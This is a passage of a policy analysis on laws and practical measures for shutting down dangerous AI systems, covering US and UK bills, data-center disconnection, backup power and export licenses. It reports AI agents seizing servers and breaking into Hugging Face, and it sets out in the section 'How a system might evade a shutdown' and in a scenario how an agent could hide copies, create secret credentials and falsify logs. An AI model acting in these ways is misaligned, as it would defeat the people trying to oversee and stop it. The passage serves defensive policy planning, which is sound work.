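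Once an order arrives, the developer must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means. Preserving the weights helps investigators and makes it possible to reverse a mistaken shutdown. But the dangerous model still exists, and a thief or the developer's future managers could restart it.

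The draft gives orders no expiry date and sets no conditions for lifting them. Lutnick's letter had the same defect. The FRONTIER Act is much better. Its provisional orders lapse after 45 days and its final orders after 90, and renewal requires a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for its withdrawal, and the secretary must withdraw it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed.

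This reverses the default in the developer's favor, which works well when the order was a mistake. When the danger persists, it creates a small new risk, because a distracted department could let an order lapse while the same weights are still on the same servers. Requiring the department to notify Congress a week before each expiry would make that unlikely and take little effort.

### Review and penalties

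A company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to rule, after which an unanswered petition counts as denied. Anthropic received its order on the afternoon of June 12, so under these rules it would have had a final answer by June 19.

Treating silence as denial stops the department from keeping a company waiting indefinitely. But it also lets the secretary reject a petition without explaining why, and the secretary is the same official who gave the order. The first independent review comes from the federal appeals court in Washington, where the company can challenge the order within 60 days. The draft sets no deadline for that court, but it doesn't bar the judges from suspending an order while they consider it, so a company with a good argument might get relief before a final ruling.

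The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, or $2 million for other violations. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine would take about 15 percent of its revenue, and it might decide to pay while it contested the order. The secretary must also give notice and offer a hearing before assessing any fine, so the fine can deter defiance but can't stop it within the week. The useful provision for acting quickly is the one that lets the secretary ask the attorney general to sue for a court order.

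There is also an exception for violations caused by a technical defect, if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a late form, but it could also excuse a shutdown switch that fails on the day the secretary orders its use, as long as the company fixes it in that time. The exception should not apply to emergency orders.

Under the FRONTIER Act, civil fines reach $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations are crimes. The threat of prosecution probably gives executives a stronger reason to obey than the fines do.

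### How much faster it would be

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Commerce would no longer have to search for a legal basis, but in June it took 41 hours or less to make its decision and find its authority. The act would do less to shorten the longer delays. A developer would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the secretary would then have no deadline for deciding.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why the length of a reporting deadline matters. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. If that discovery had started a 15-day clock, the report would have been due on July 20, nine days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began and the same day OpenAI made the connection itself. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the intrusion.

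Even if a government had received the July 8 report, it might have done nothing, and OpenAI could have argued that a server takeover during an evaluation was not a reportable incident. Rep. Trahan's office lists loss of control among the incidents that developers must report, and it appears to apply the evaluation exception only to models that deceive their developers. Still, three days' warning is worth having, and a 15-day reporting deadline would have been useless.

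The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act also differ in what starts the clock. Under the AI Kill Switch Act it starts when the developer "becomes aware" of a covered incident, so it may never start if employees see an alert and decide it is harmless, as OpenAI's did on June 27. Under the FRONTIER Act it starts once the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. An investigator could later show that the company had those facts, whatever its staff concluded from them. For the largest developers, the bill separately requires an independent assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

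### Leaving the switch with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews.

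Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that he also called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day without first hearing from the people in it. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards.

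Kennedy rejected the committee because another study could mean further delay. He conceded that his bill was imperfect but called it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. He told Fox News that his fellow Republicans had no appetite for doing anything. He had some reason to be impatient, because Congress had passed no guardrails on AI development in the three years since Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives to sketch a plan.

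Paul's worry about scope is a reason to add thresholds, and the House bills have them. A program that checks prescriptions would rarely involve $100 million of compute, but one built on a large commercial model might be covered, because the Kill Switch Act also applies to companies that run systems incorporating such a model. His procedural complaint is stronger, because hearings tend to find flaws like the undefined testing exclusion and the 30-day escape clause.

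Kennedy's arrangement speeds up only the execution of a shutdown, and only when the company wants to stop. The company can act without proving anything to a government, which is a real advantage in an overnight emergency. But OpenAI could have stopped its evaluations in June and July, and its staff let them continue after the first alert. A better shutdown mechanism would not have changed that decision. The company also bears all the losses from stopping, while much of the harm from continuing falls on others.

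### A power over data centers

The British proposal comes closest to a supply cutoff because it covers the data centers where AI runs. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative member of Parliament, proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with backing from the campaign group ControlAI. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, it would let the secretary of state, a government minister, shut down data centers or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

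An order to a data center works even if the developer is uncooperative, foreign or unknown, and even if the model has no customers or its owner has no revenue. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment in advance and hold regular emergency exercises. This should make shutdowns faster, although backup power and shared buildings complicate disconnection. A data center could restart only once it had taken measures against the danger and begun monitoring for incidents.

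A national shutdown power applies only within the country's borders. A British minister, for example, could stop a model running in Leeds but not one that serves British users from Virginia.

The amendment would also require the government to give operators as much notice as possible, so that they can challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Notice protects a company that has done nothing wrong, but it might defeat the order if the project intends to evade it. Copying a model with one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, so an hour's warning would be ample time to move it abroad. Drafters could drop the advance notice and let the operator go to court on the day the order takes effect. They could also have the minister freeze outgoing data first.

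The four proposals answer the main questions as follows.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | UK amendment | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of state | The developer |
| Grounds for stopping | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | The developer's own judgment |
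| Who has to act | The developer | The developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly taking part | The data center operator | The developer |
| Model used only by its developer | Doubtful | Covered | Covered if it runs in a UK data center | Probably not covered, since the duty falls on sellers |
| Who reviews the order | The same secretary, then an appeals court | A hearing, then two levels of federal court | The High Court | No government order to review |

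### What existing US powers already allow

The government already has some authority to build on. Under export controls, Commerce can send chip sellers the kind of letter it sent Anthropic. It can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to send that company controlled American goods. In November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The department can extend its controls this far without waiting for Congress.

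The second tool is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, once the president has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. A president could bar American chip sellers, repair firms and cloud companies from dealing with a named foreign AI project, and could sign the declaration and the ban on the same day.

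The act exempts information and informational materials. Federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer would surely argue that a model's answers qualify. Chips and electricity plainly don't qualify, so the exemption is a bigger obstacle to banning access to a model than to cutting off its supplies.

Both tools are therefore strongest against a foreign project that depends on American suppliers. Neither gives the government an obvious way to make a US cloud company stop serving an American developer that has American owners and staff. The two House bills would fill part of that gap by authorizing orders to the developer. None of these laws or bills clearly lets an official order a domestic utility or chip seller to cut off a domestic project because its AI is dangerous.

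Having a power does not ensure that an agency will use it promptly, either. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, on suspicion of smuggling restricted chips to China. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to Lau and colleagues, citing *The New York Times*. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, roughly a year later. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

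### Due process and the danger of abuse

The most basic objection to these powers is that the government punishes a company before hearing its side. The company could lose its main product for a week before anyone outside the department examined the evidence.

American law allows the government to act before a hearing in an emergency if a prompt review follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt mining immediately when it endangered the public. That law gave the government five days to answer a request for relief, the same period as in the AI Kill Switch Act. But danger at a mine is usually easier to establish than a model's intentions, and the Kill Switch draft offers no hearing on the order itself before a company reaches court. The FRONTIER Act provides an expedited hearing at which the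 secretary must justify the order, which looks more likely to survive a court challenge. The hearing does not delay the emergency response, since the order is already in force.

Abuse for political or commercial ends is harder to guard against. An administration could use a shutdown, or the threat of one, to punish a developer it dislikes. The June episode lends this worry some support, because Lutnick gave no reason in his letter and officials' complaints about Anthropic were as much about trust as about the jailbreak. The public might not learn more under the Kill Switch draft, which would require the secretary to report each order to Congress but would exempt any nonpublic information the company submits from freedom-of-information laws.

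Supporters can reply that the government already has broader and vaguer powers. Lutnick needed no written finding and gave no expiry date. A law with defined incidents, deadlines and a named court would constrain officials more than existing powers do, and Lieu defends the bill by arguing that the government needs "clear authority and process." The argument holds only if the new power replaces the old ones. The Kill Switch draft has no clause replacing them, so a secretary who found no covered incident could still ask Commerce for another export letter.

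The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still get around this limit by giving a different reason. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, lawyers would have to work out whether a Homeland Security order issued after an incident was really about imminent risk. Congress would do better to give the power to one department.

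A secretary with friends or investments in the industry could also abuse these powers by not using them, since all of them are discretionary. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The FRONTIER Act would give his office sole charge of emergency orders. Requiring the secretary to give a written answer to every referral from an independent assessor, whether or not he issues an order, would leave a record for Congress to examine.

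### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of the three US bills has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, which ends when the new Congress begins on January 3. If it did not pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position to do so, because on November 18 House Democrats elected him to chair their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber.

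Lau and colleagues cite Politico's reporting that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, but not the emergency orders.

Kennedy's bill did not advance on the September day when Paul objected, and it too would need to be reintroduced in January. In Britain, the amendment had the support of only 11 of the 650 MPs and no government endorsement when Computer Weekly reported on it.

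Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points to bipartisan interest but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If President Trump vetoed a shutdown bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

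## Making a shutdown order executable

Even if Congress passes one of these bills over a veto, and a secretary signs a lawful order within an hour of learning about a dangerous system, every chip will still be running when the order is signed. Somebody then has to find out which buildings hold the machines, reach a person who can switch them off, and check that they have stopped. A statute does little to shorten these steps unless people have prepared for them.

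*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab dated October 28, concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its power quickly. It identifies a court order as the realistic route if the companies involved would not act voluntarily. It calls cutting power from the grid, which people often suggest as a last resort, "at best a weak backstop."

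### Six ways to stop a system

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in escalating order, ending with the bluntest and most costly. They use "deployer" to mean any company that runs a model, whether or not it built the model. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give access to accounts.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
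| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, canceling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
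| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center landlord | Officials must reach many private parties, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses compute outside US jurisdiction |

The first two rungs already show signs of weakness. In tests, AI agents have obtained and used credentials that their operators didn't know about, and they may be able to get around monitoring.

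Grid disconnection matters only if the earlier responses fail. They could fail because the developer refuses to act or can't, because the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because people take too long to agree that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause all of these failures together by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. But people can be slow to agree even without a hostile system, as OpenAI's handling of the June 27 alert showed.

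The main example is deliberately modest. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center, which houses many companies' machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the intrusions. The model's developer can't intervene because its license gave it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

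The AI Kill Switch Act would help little here. The firm running the agent is probably too small for the bill to cover, and the developer has nothing to switch off. The building's landlord could probably stop the agent within minutes by cutting power to the firm's racks, if someone had told the landlord which racks they were. Switching off power at the rack would also cut off the backup generators, because they feed the building's circuits upstream of that switch.

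### Matching the incident to the switch

Feldgoise and colleagues approach shutdown by starting with the kind of incident. At each level they describe, the owner of a switch can usually act narrowly or broadly. At the network level, the owner could block a single internet address or disconnect many. At the infrastructure level, the owner could disconnect one chip or a whole data center.

If a malicious customer is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the customer's internet address, restrict access to the model's interface, block the software that connects the model to its tools, or disconnect chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once, which more people have to coordinate.

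Before they send an order, officials therefore need to know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. In the colocation example, finding the origin is the hard part, and the rest follows fairly easily once officials know the building and the tenant.

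Officials can delay a shutdown if they search for the least disruptive measure by trying the options in order. If they gave each rung of the Brown ladder two hours to work, they would reach the sixth after ten hours. They would do better to alert the owners at every level at the start, use the narrowest measure that seems likely to work, and have the broader ones ready.

Starting with the broadest measure would save time but could cause serious harm. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Shutting down a widely used model, or a building shared by unrelated tenants, could disrupt a hospital or water company that had nothing to do with the incident.

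### Why cutting grid power may not stop the computing

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown order could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

The main obstacle is legal, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order it, but the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues base their case on a smaller emergency because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. Even if officials ignored the law, utility engineers would still need to know which lines feed the right building, and its generators could still start.

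The white paper cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Its summary doesn't name them, but two incidents in Virginia fit the description. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Christie, 2026) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* account of both. According to the *Journal*, about 70 data centers, rather than 60, took part in the mass switch to generators in the summer of 2024. In February 2025, after another high-voltage line malfunctioned, about 40 data centers that had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes did the same.

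These incidents show little about how long a site can run on backup power. After a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, data centers there did so for several days, according to the state's environmental agency, cited in Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*.

A site running on diesel can operate only as long as its fuel lasts. Roughly calculated, a 50-megawatt site burns around 3,500 gallons an hour, so 168,000 gallons would last 48 hours at full load. If the operator switched off four-fifths of the machines, the same fuel would last nearly ten days. The remaining machines might be enough for a dangerous system to keep working, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Blocking fuel deliveries would help only once the tanks ran low.

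Some data centers generate their own power, which leaves a utility little or nothing to disconnect. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* (2026) describes sites that rely on their own generators until full grid service is available. Fully off-grid sites may turn out to be rarer than planned because investors lack good information about their reliability, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

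Grid disconnection can also harm people who have nothing to do with the project. Mike Bryson of PJM said the 2024 and 2025 incidents, each involving less than 2,000 megawatts, caused concern but no emergency. He worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, August 2026) describes the loss of more than 3,000 megawatts of data center demand in Virginia. 404 Media reported that when one data center disconnected from PJM's grid, the power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. Officials who want to cut off several large sites at once should involve the grid operator, which can reduce generation to match.

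Colgan and colleagues conclude that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. This is right about electricity in the US bills, but it slightly understates the AI Kill Switch Act's requirements for working switches and compliance checks. The British amendment, which is outside the white paper's scope, deals more fully with carrying out an order.

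### How a system might evade a shutdown

An AI system might already have copies on other machines, or keep access through accounts nobody has listed. It might tamper with the computers that carry the order or report false results afterward. Colgan and colleagues add that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the system can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

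An AI system can move to other computers more easily if it doesn't have to take its model's weights with it. An agent is often a small program that sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. The program can run on almost any computer, but the company hosting the model can still refuse its requests. A system that has copied its own weights doesn't depend on that company, but a large model needs powerful hardware, which limits where it can run.

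Some of that hardware will be beyond the government's reach, as Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*. She expects kill switches to help, but not completely. RAND's Michael Vermeer thinks local cutoffs could have been enough for the incidents so far, according to Hall (2026) in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. He seems right, but a local cutoff depends on defenders knowing where the system is running.

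A sudden jump in capability would be harder to handle. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes shutting down servers faster as perhaps "a minor palliative" in that case. Preparation is more promising against a system that is dangerous but still limited, like the agent in the Brown example. Even there, operators should cut outgoing network connections before the power, or at the same time, so that losing some machines doesn't alert the system on the rest.

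### Registers and contacts

The first thing to prepare is a register of sites and chips. It would list who owns and rents the chips at each site, which switches and network lines serve each tenant, and what backup power is available. Officials could transmit an order faster because they would know whom to call, and they could find a system faster once they suspected one.

Texas has the beginnings of such a register for electricity. Under the state law *S.B. No. 6* (Texas Legislature, 2025), large power users must tell their utility about backup generators that can supply at least half of a site's demand, and the utility passes this on to ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, according to the University of Texas summary by COMPASS (2025). *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) describes draft connection rules that would apply to new users of 75 megawatts or more.

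A threshold of 75 megawatts is far too high for finding an AI system. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 75 megawatts supplies 50,000 chips, but a thousand chips could run a large model on 1.5 megawatts. A register for shutdowns should therefore record chip counts and information from landlords about their tenants. If 2,000 sites each spent 200 hours a year on it at $100 an hour, the cost would be $40 million a year. Keeping the register secret would be a bigger worry, since thieves and saboteurs could use it. Gaps would show up when inspectors found unlisted machines or when chip sellers' delivery records didn't match the entries.

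Companies need a smaller inventory of their own. A DigiCert executive quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advises them to list all their agents and give each workload its own identity, so that staff can withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others. This makes credentials quicker to cancel, but it can't cover an identity that an agent has secretly made for itself.

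Officials also need named contacts on call at all hours, so that they don't spend 75 minutes trying to reach someone, as they did in June. A contact should be able to act without consulting a lawyer, which probably requires a law protecting companies that obey a genuine order. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people and costs perhaps $1 million a year, while a rota of existing engineers with phones would cost much less.

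Backup contacts matter most when an order has to reach many companies. Suppose a network disconnection requires 12 companies to act, and officials have a 95 percent chance of reaching each one in time. The chance of reaching all 12 is only 54 percent. If each company named three people who independently had an 80 percent chance of answering, the chance of reaching all 12 would rise to 91 percent. Unannounced test calls would show when the contact list was out of date.

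### Orders that nobody can forge

A saboteur could impersonate an official and send a false shutdown order. Each order should therefore carry a digital signature that the recipient can check against a key it already holds, as well as a serial number and an expiry time so that nobody can reuse an old order. If the signing system failed, the recipient could check the order by calling back on a number from the register.

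Authenticating a shutdown order removes the delay while a night-shift engineer works out whether it is real. Authentication costs little, but a lost key or an absent signatory could block a genuine order, so at least two officials in different places should each be able to sign. The channel for sending orders also has to work without the developer's network, in case the dangerous system controls that network. A test would mix forged orders with genuine ones, and either obeying a forgery or refusing a genuine order would count as a failure.

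### Disconnection equipment

Texas also shows how a government can have cutoff equipment installed in advance. A 2025 law requires large customers connected to the high-voltage transmission system to install equipment that lets utilities reduce their load during emergency power cuts, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that the governor signed the law in June 2025 and that it lets the grid operator disconnect these customers remotely.

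The equipment duty covers only connections made after December 31, 2025, so older data centers are unaffected, and it exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The law is also meant for grid emergencies, not AI shutdowns. A separate provision lets ERCOT tell customers to either cut their load or run their backup generators. A data center that starts its generators relieves the grid, but its chips keep working.

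Notice is another difference. In a case about a data center that shares a site with a power plant, Texas regulators required ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes' warning "when practicable," according to the law firm White & Case. Such warning makes sense in a power shortage, but in an AI emergency it has the same drawback as the notice in the British amendment.

An AI shutdown law could adopt the Texas approach of remotely controlled equipment but put the switches inside the building, with one for each tenant or hall. To shut down a whole site, a second control would keep the backup generators from taking over. These controls would make an order faster to carry out and remove the delay caused by backup power.

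Installing the switch costs least in new buildings. In an existing one, the lost computing time may cost more than the parts. If chips rent for $2.50 an hour, each hour of downtime at a site with 50,000 of them costs $125,000. Developers would also resist any rule that took away their backup power. Some PJM and Southwest Power Pool rules for energy shortages already seem to imply such a restriction, and an analyst quoted in Microgrid Knowledge's *AI Demand Swings Could Jeopardize Both Co-located Energy Facilities and the Grid* says it could be a deal breaker. Companies might object less to a control that officials could use only in a declared AI emergency. Engineers should test both that the switch opens when ordered and that it doesn't cut off a tenant without an order.

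### Drills and proof that the machines stopped

Drills reveal which of the other preparations don't work. One drill might begin at 3 a.m. with a signed order, an unreachable first contact and logs that falsely show success. Observers would time each step. A two-hour stop would cost $25,000 in lost rent for a hall of 5,000 chips and $250,000 for a 50,000-chip site. Four of the smaller drills and one large one each year would cost $350,000, about 0.03 percent of what the 50,000-chip site would earn if its chips were rented continuously.

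A company would probably not pay even that much without a legal duty. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when building one is trivial, because a shutdown hurts their operations and competitive position. The same is true of shutdown drills. An operator can pass a drill by preparing for the announced date, so regulators should choose some of the dates themselves.

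Officials need proof that a shutdown worked before deciding whether to take a broader measure. Without it, they might wait for hours while a site keeps running, or cut off a whole building unnecessarily. The proof should come from sources that the system can't alter, such as electricity meters read by hand, generator fuel gauges and an inspector looking at the racks. In shared buildings, separate meters for each tenant are worth the expense because the 1.5 megawatts that a thousand chips draw could otherwise be hidden by normal variation in a 75-megawatt site's load.

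Stopping one site doesn't prove that the system has stopped everywhere. After halting the main model in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI needed four more days to find and shut down a related version. Inspectors would need the register to know which other sites to check. They would also have to keep reading the meters until officials lifted the order, since the operator could restart the chips as soon as the inspectors left.

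## Export licenses that lapse unless renewed

When an export license expires, supply stops unless an official has renewed it, so no one has to send a shutdown order. US licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking machines usually run for years, but since the start of 2026 two South Korean chipmakers have needed American approval every year.

### How the licenses work

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, which covers licensing under the US export rules, sets a standard license term of four years. BIS can set a different term on any license, so the government could issue 90-day licenses for AI chips without a new law. BIS already issues very short licenses to exporters facing emergencies of their own, and these expire by the end of the following month.

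Each license for goods caps the quantity and total value. It names the buyer and the permitted use, and can carry conditions, such as requiring the buyer to file reports. Some conditions bind the buyer after shipment, for as long as the item would need a license. BIS could therefore ask for usage reports long after the chips arrive. If the buyer stopped reporting, the chips would keep working, and the government could only impose penalties or refuse the next license.

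Section 750.8 lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any license before it expires, without notice, and BIS can order a carrier to unload or return goods already in transit. The license holder need not have done anything wrong. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) explained when it amended the rule, the government may revoke a license because it has since developed a foreign policy interest in stopping the export.

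Revocation is faster once officials have decided to act, but expiry helps when they can't agree or nobody has reviewed the case. The average wait for expiry is six months with an annual license and two years with a four-year license. At a four-month doubling time, those waits equal 1.5 and six doublings.

Some exports need no license until BIS writes to the seller, as it did to Anthropic in June. Part 744 of the export rules allows such letters. Under section 744.21, for example, BIS can notify an individual company that certain exports need a license because they might reach a military user in China or several other countries. An official can give this notice by phone if a written version follows within two working days.

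Nvidia disclosed that it received a notice of this kind on April 9, 2025, requiring a license to sell its H20 AI chip to China, and that the government said five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed that he would allow the sales, but a news report that summer found that BIS had still issued no licenses, according to JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments*. BIS imposed the requirement in a day but took months to grant an exception that the secretary supported.

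A general rule can take effect almost as quickly as a letter. On Monday, November 16, 2026, Commerce announced that chip manufacturers abroad would need a license to make advanced chips for Chinese companies. The rule took effect that Thursday, and Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC halted some shipments while they waited for licenses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

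### The Korean factories in China

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. These factories depend on American chipmaking equipment. Data centers need large amounts of memory as well as AI processors.

Until the end of 2025, both companies had "validated end-user" status, which let suppliers ship eligible equipment, software and technology to named, government-approved factories without individual licenses. The status had no end date. On August 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was closing what it called a loophole. Its formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), appeared on September 2 and took effect on December 31, giving the companies 120 days to obtain licenses. The rule covered Samsung, SK Hynix and the Dalian plant, which was still listed under its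 former owner, Intel.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it intended to grant the companies licenses to run their existing factories, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It expected 1,000 additional license applications a year.

The replacement came one day before the deadline. Washington granted both companies an annual license to bring in equipment during 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder (2025) on December 30. The approval covers only that year, and the companies have to apply again for each later one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). It also limits quantities and excludes equipment for upgrades or expansion, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces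 dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

The government can now stop American equipment from reaching the factories by not issuing the next license. Under the old system, stopping supply took a decision by a committee of several departments, and BIS then allowed 120 days before the change took effect. Officials also learn from each year's application what the factories want to import.

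The companies have to plan factories that operate for decades around a permission that lasts 12 months. SK Hynix wants to fill an empty hall at Dalian with American equipment and use the revenue to help pay for two plants in New York, an investment of about $45 billion. *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), another Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, says executives of its American subsidiary have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has refused to allow an expansion, but the Commerce Department has not formally denied the license. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that Washington is burdening the same companies whose investment it is trying to attract.

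The dispute also shows why a lapse may be less automatic than it looks. If the government let the 2027 license lapse, it would anger an ally and might lose a factory it wants in New York, so officials have strong reasons to renew, whatever they think of the risk. A reversed default helps most when officials are slow or undecided, and much less when they have already decided that stopping exports would be too damaging.

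In early November, an industry source told Newspim that equipment was arriving at Dalian normally under the 2026 license. The two sides were still negotiating the license to maintain the plant in 2027. If nobody signs it by December 31, shipments of American equipment will have to stop, without any official finding that the factories have become more dangerous.

It is unclear how strict the ban on upgrades is in practice. In October, Kommersant (2026) relayed a Reuters report that both companies were modernizing their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory, and Samsung said it was doing so in close cooperation with Washington. The companies may be using equipment from other countries, or officials may treat some improvements as maintenance. A license that allows upkeep but forbids upgrades should define the difference by machine type.

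### What a lapse stops

A lapsed license, like a sales ban, stops only future deliveries. House Republicans disclosed in November that Commerce had licensed nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. It is unclear how many of those chips sellers have delivered, and a lapse would stop only the rest.

The table gives rough estimates of how soon each kind of lapse would reduce an AI project's compute, assuming the license covers the item and the project can't buy it elsewhere.

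| Supply | What stops | What keeps running | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Deliveries | Installed chips and any stockpile | Growth stops, but current compute doesn't fall |
| Spare parts for servers | New parts | Machines that haven't failed, and others while spares last | A slow decline over months |
| Software and firmware updates | New versions | The installed version | Little, unless a fault or security flaw needs a fix |
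| Servicing of chipmaking machines | Visits, parts and remote support | The machines, until they break or lose precision | None at first, then a shortage of new chips |
| New chipmaking machines | Expansion and replacement | Existing production lines | Probably a year or more |

Chipmaking machines depend on their supplier much more than AI chips do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. These machines need regular maintenance, replacement parts and software updates, most of which only ASML can provide. A factory that loses this support can't keep all its machines working for long.

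Governments have already used this dependence. In October 2022, days after the United States restricted American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's licenses to service machines and supply parts in China expire at the end of that year. When such a license expires, the servicing it covers must stop unless the government renews it, and this requires no special equipment in the machine.

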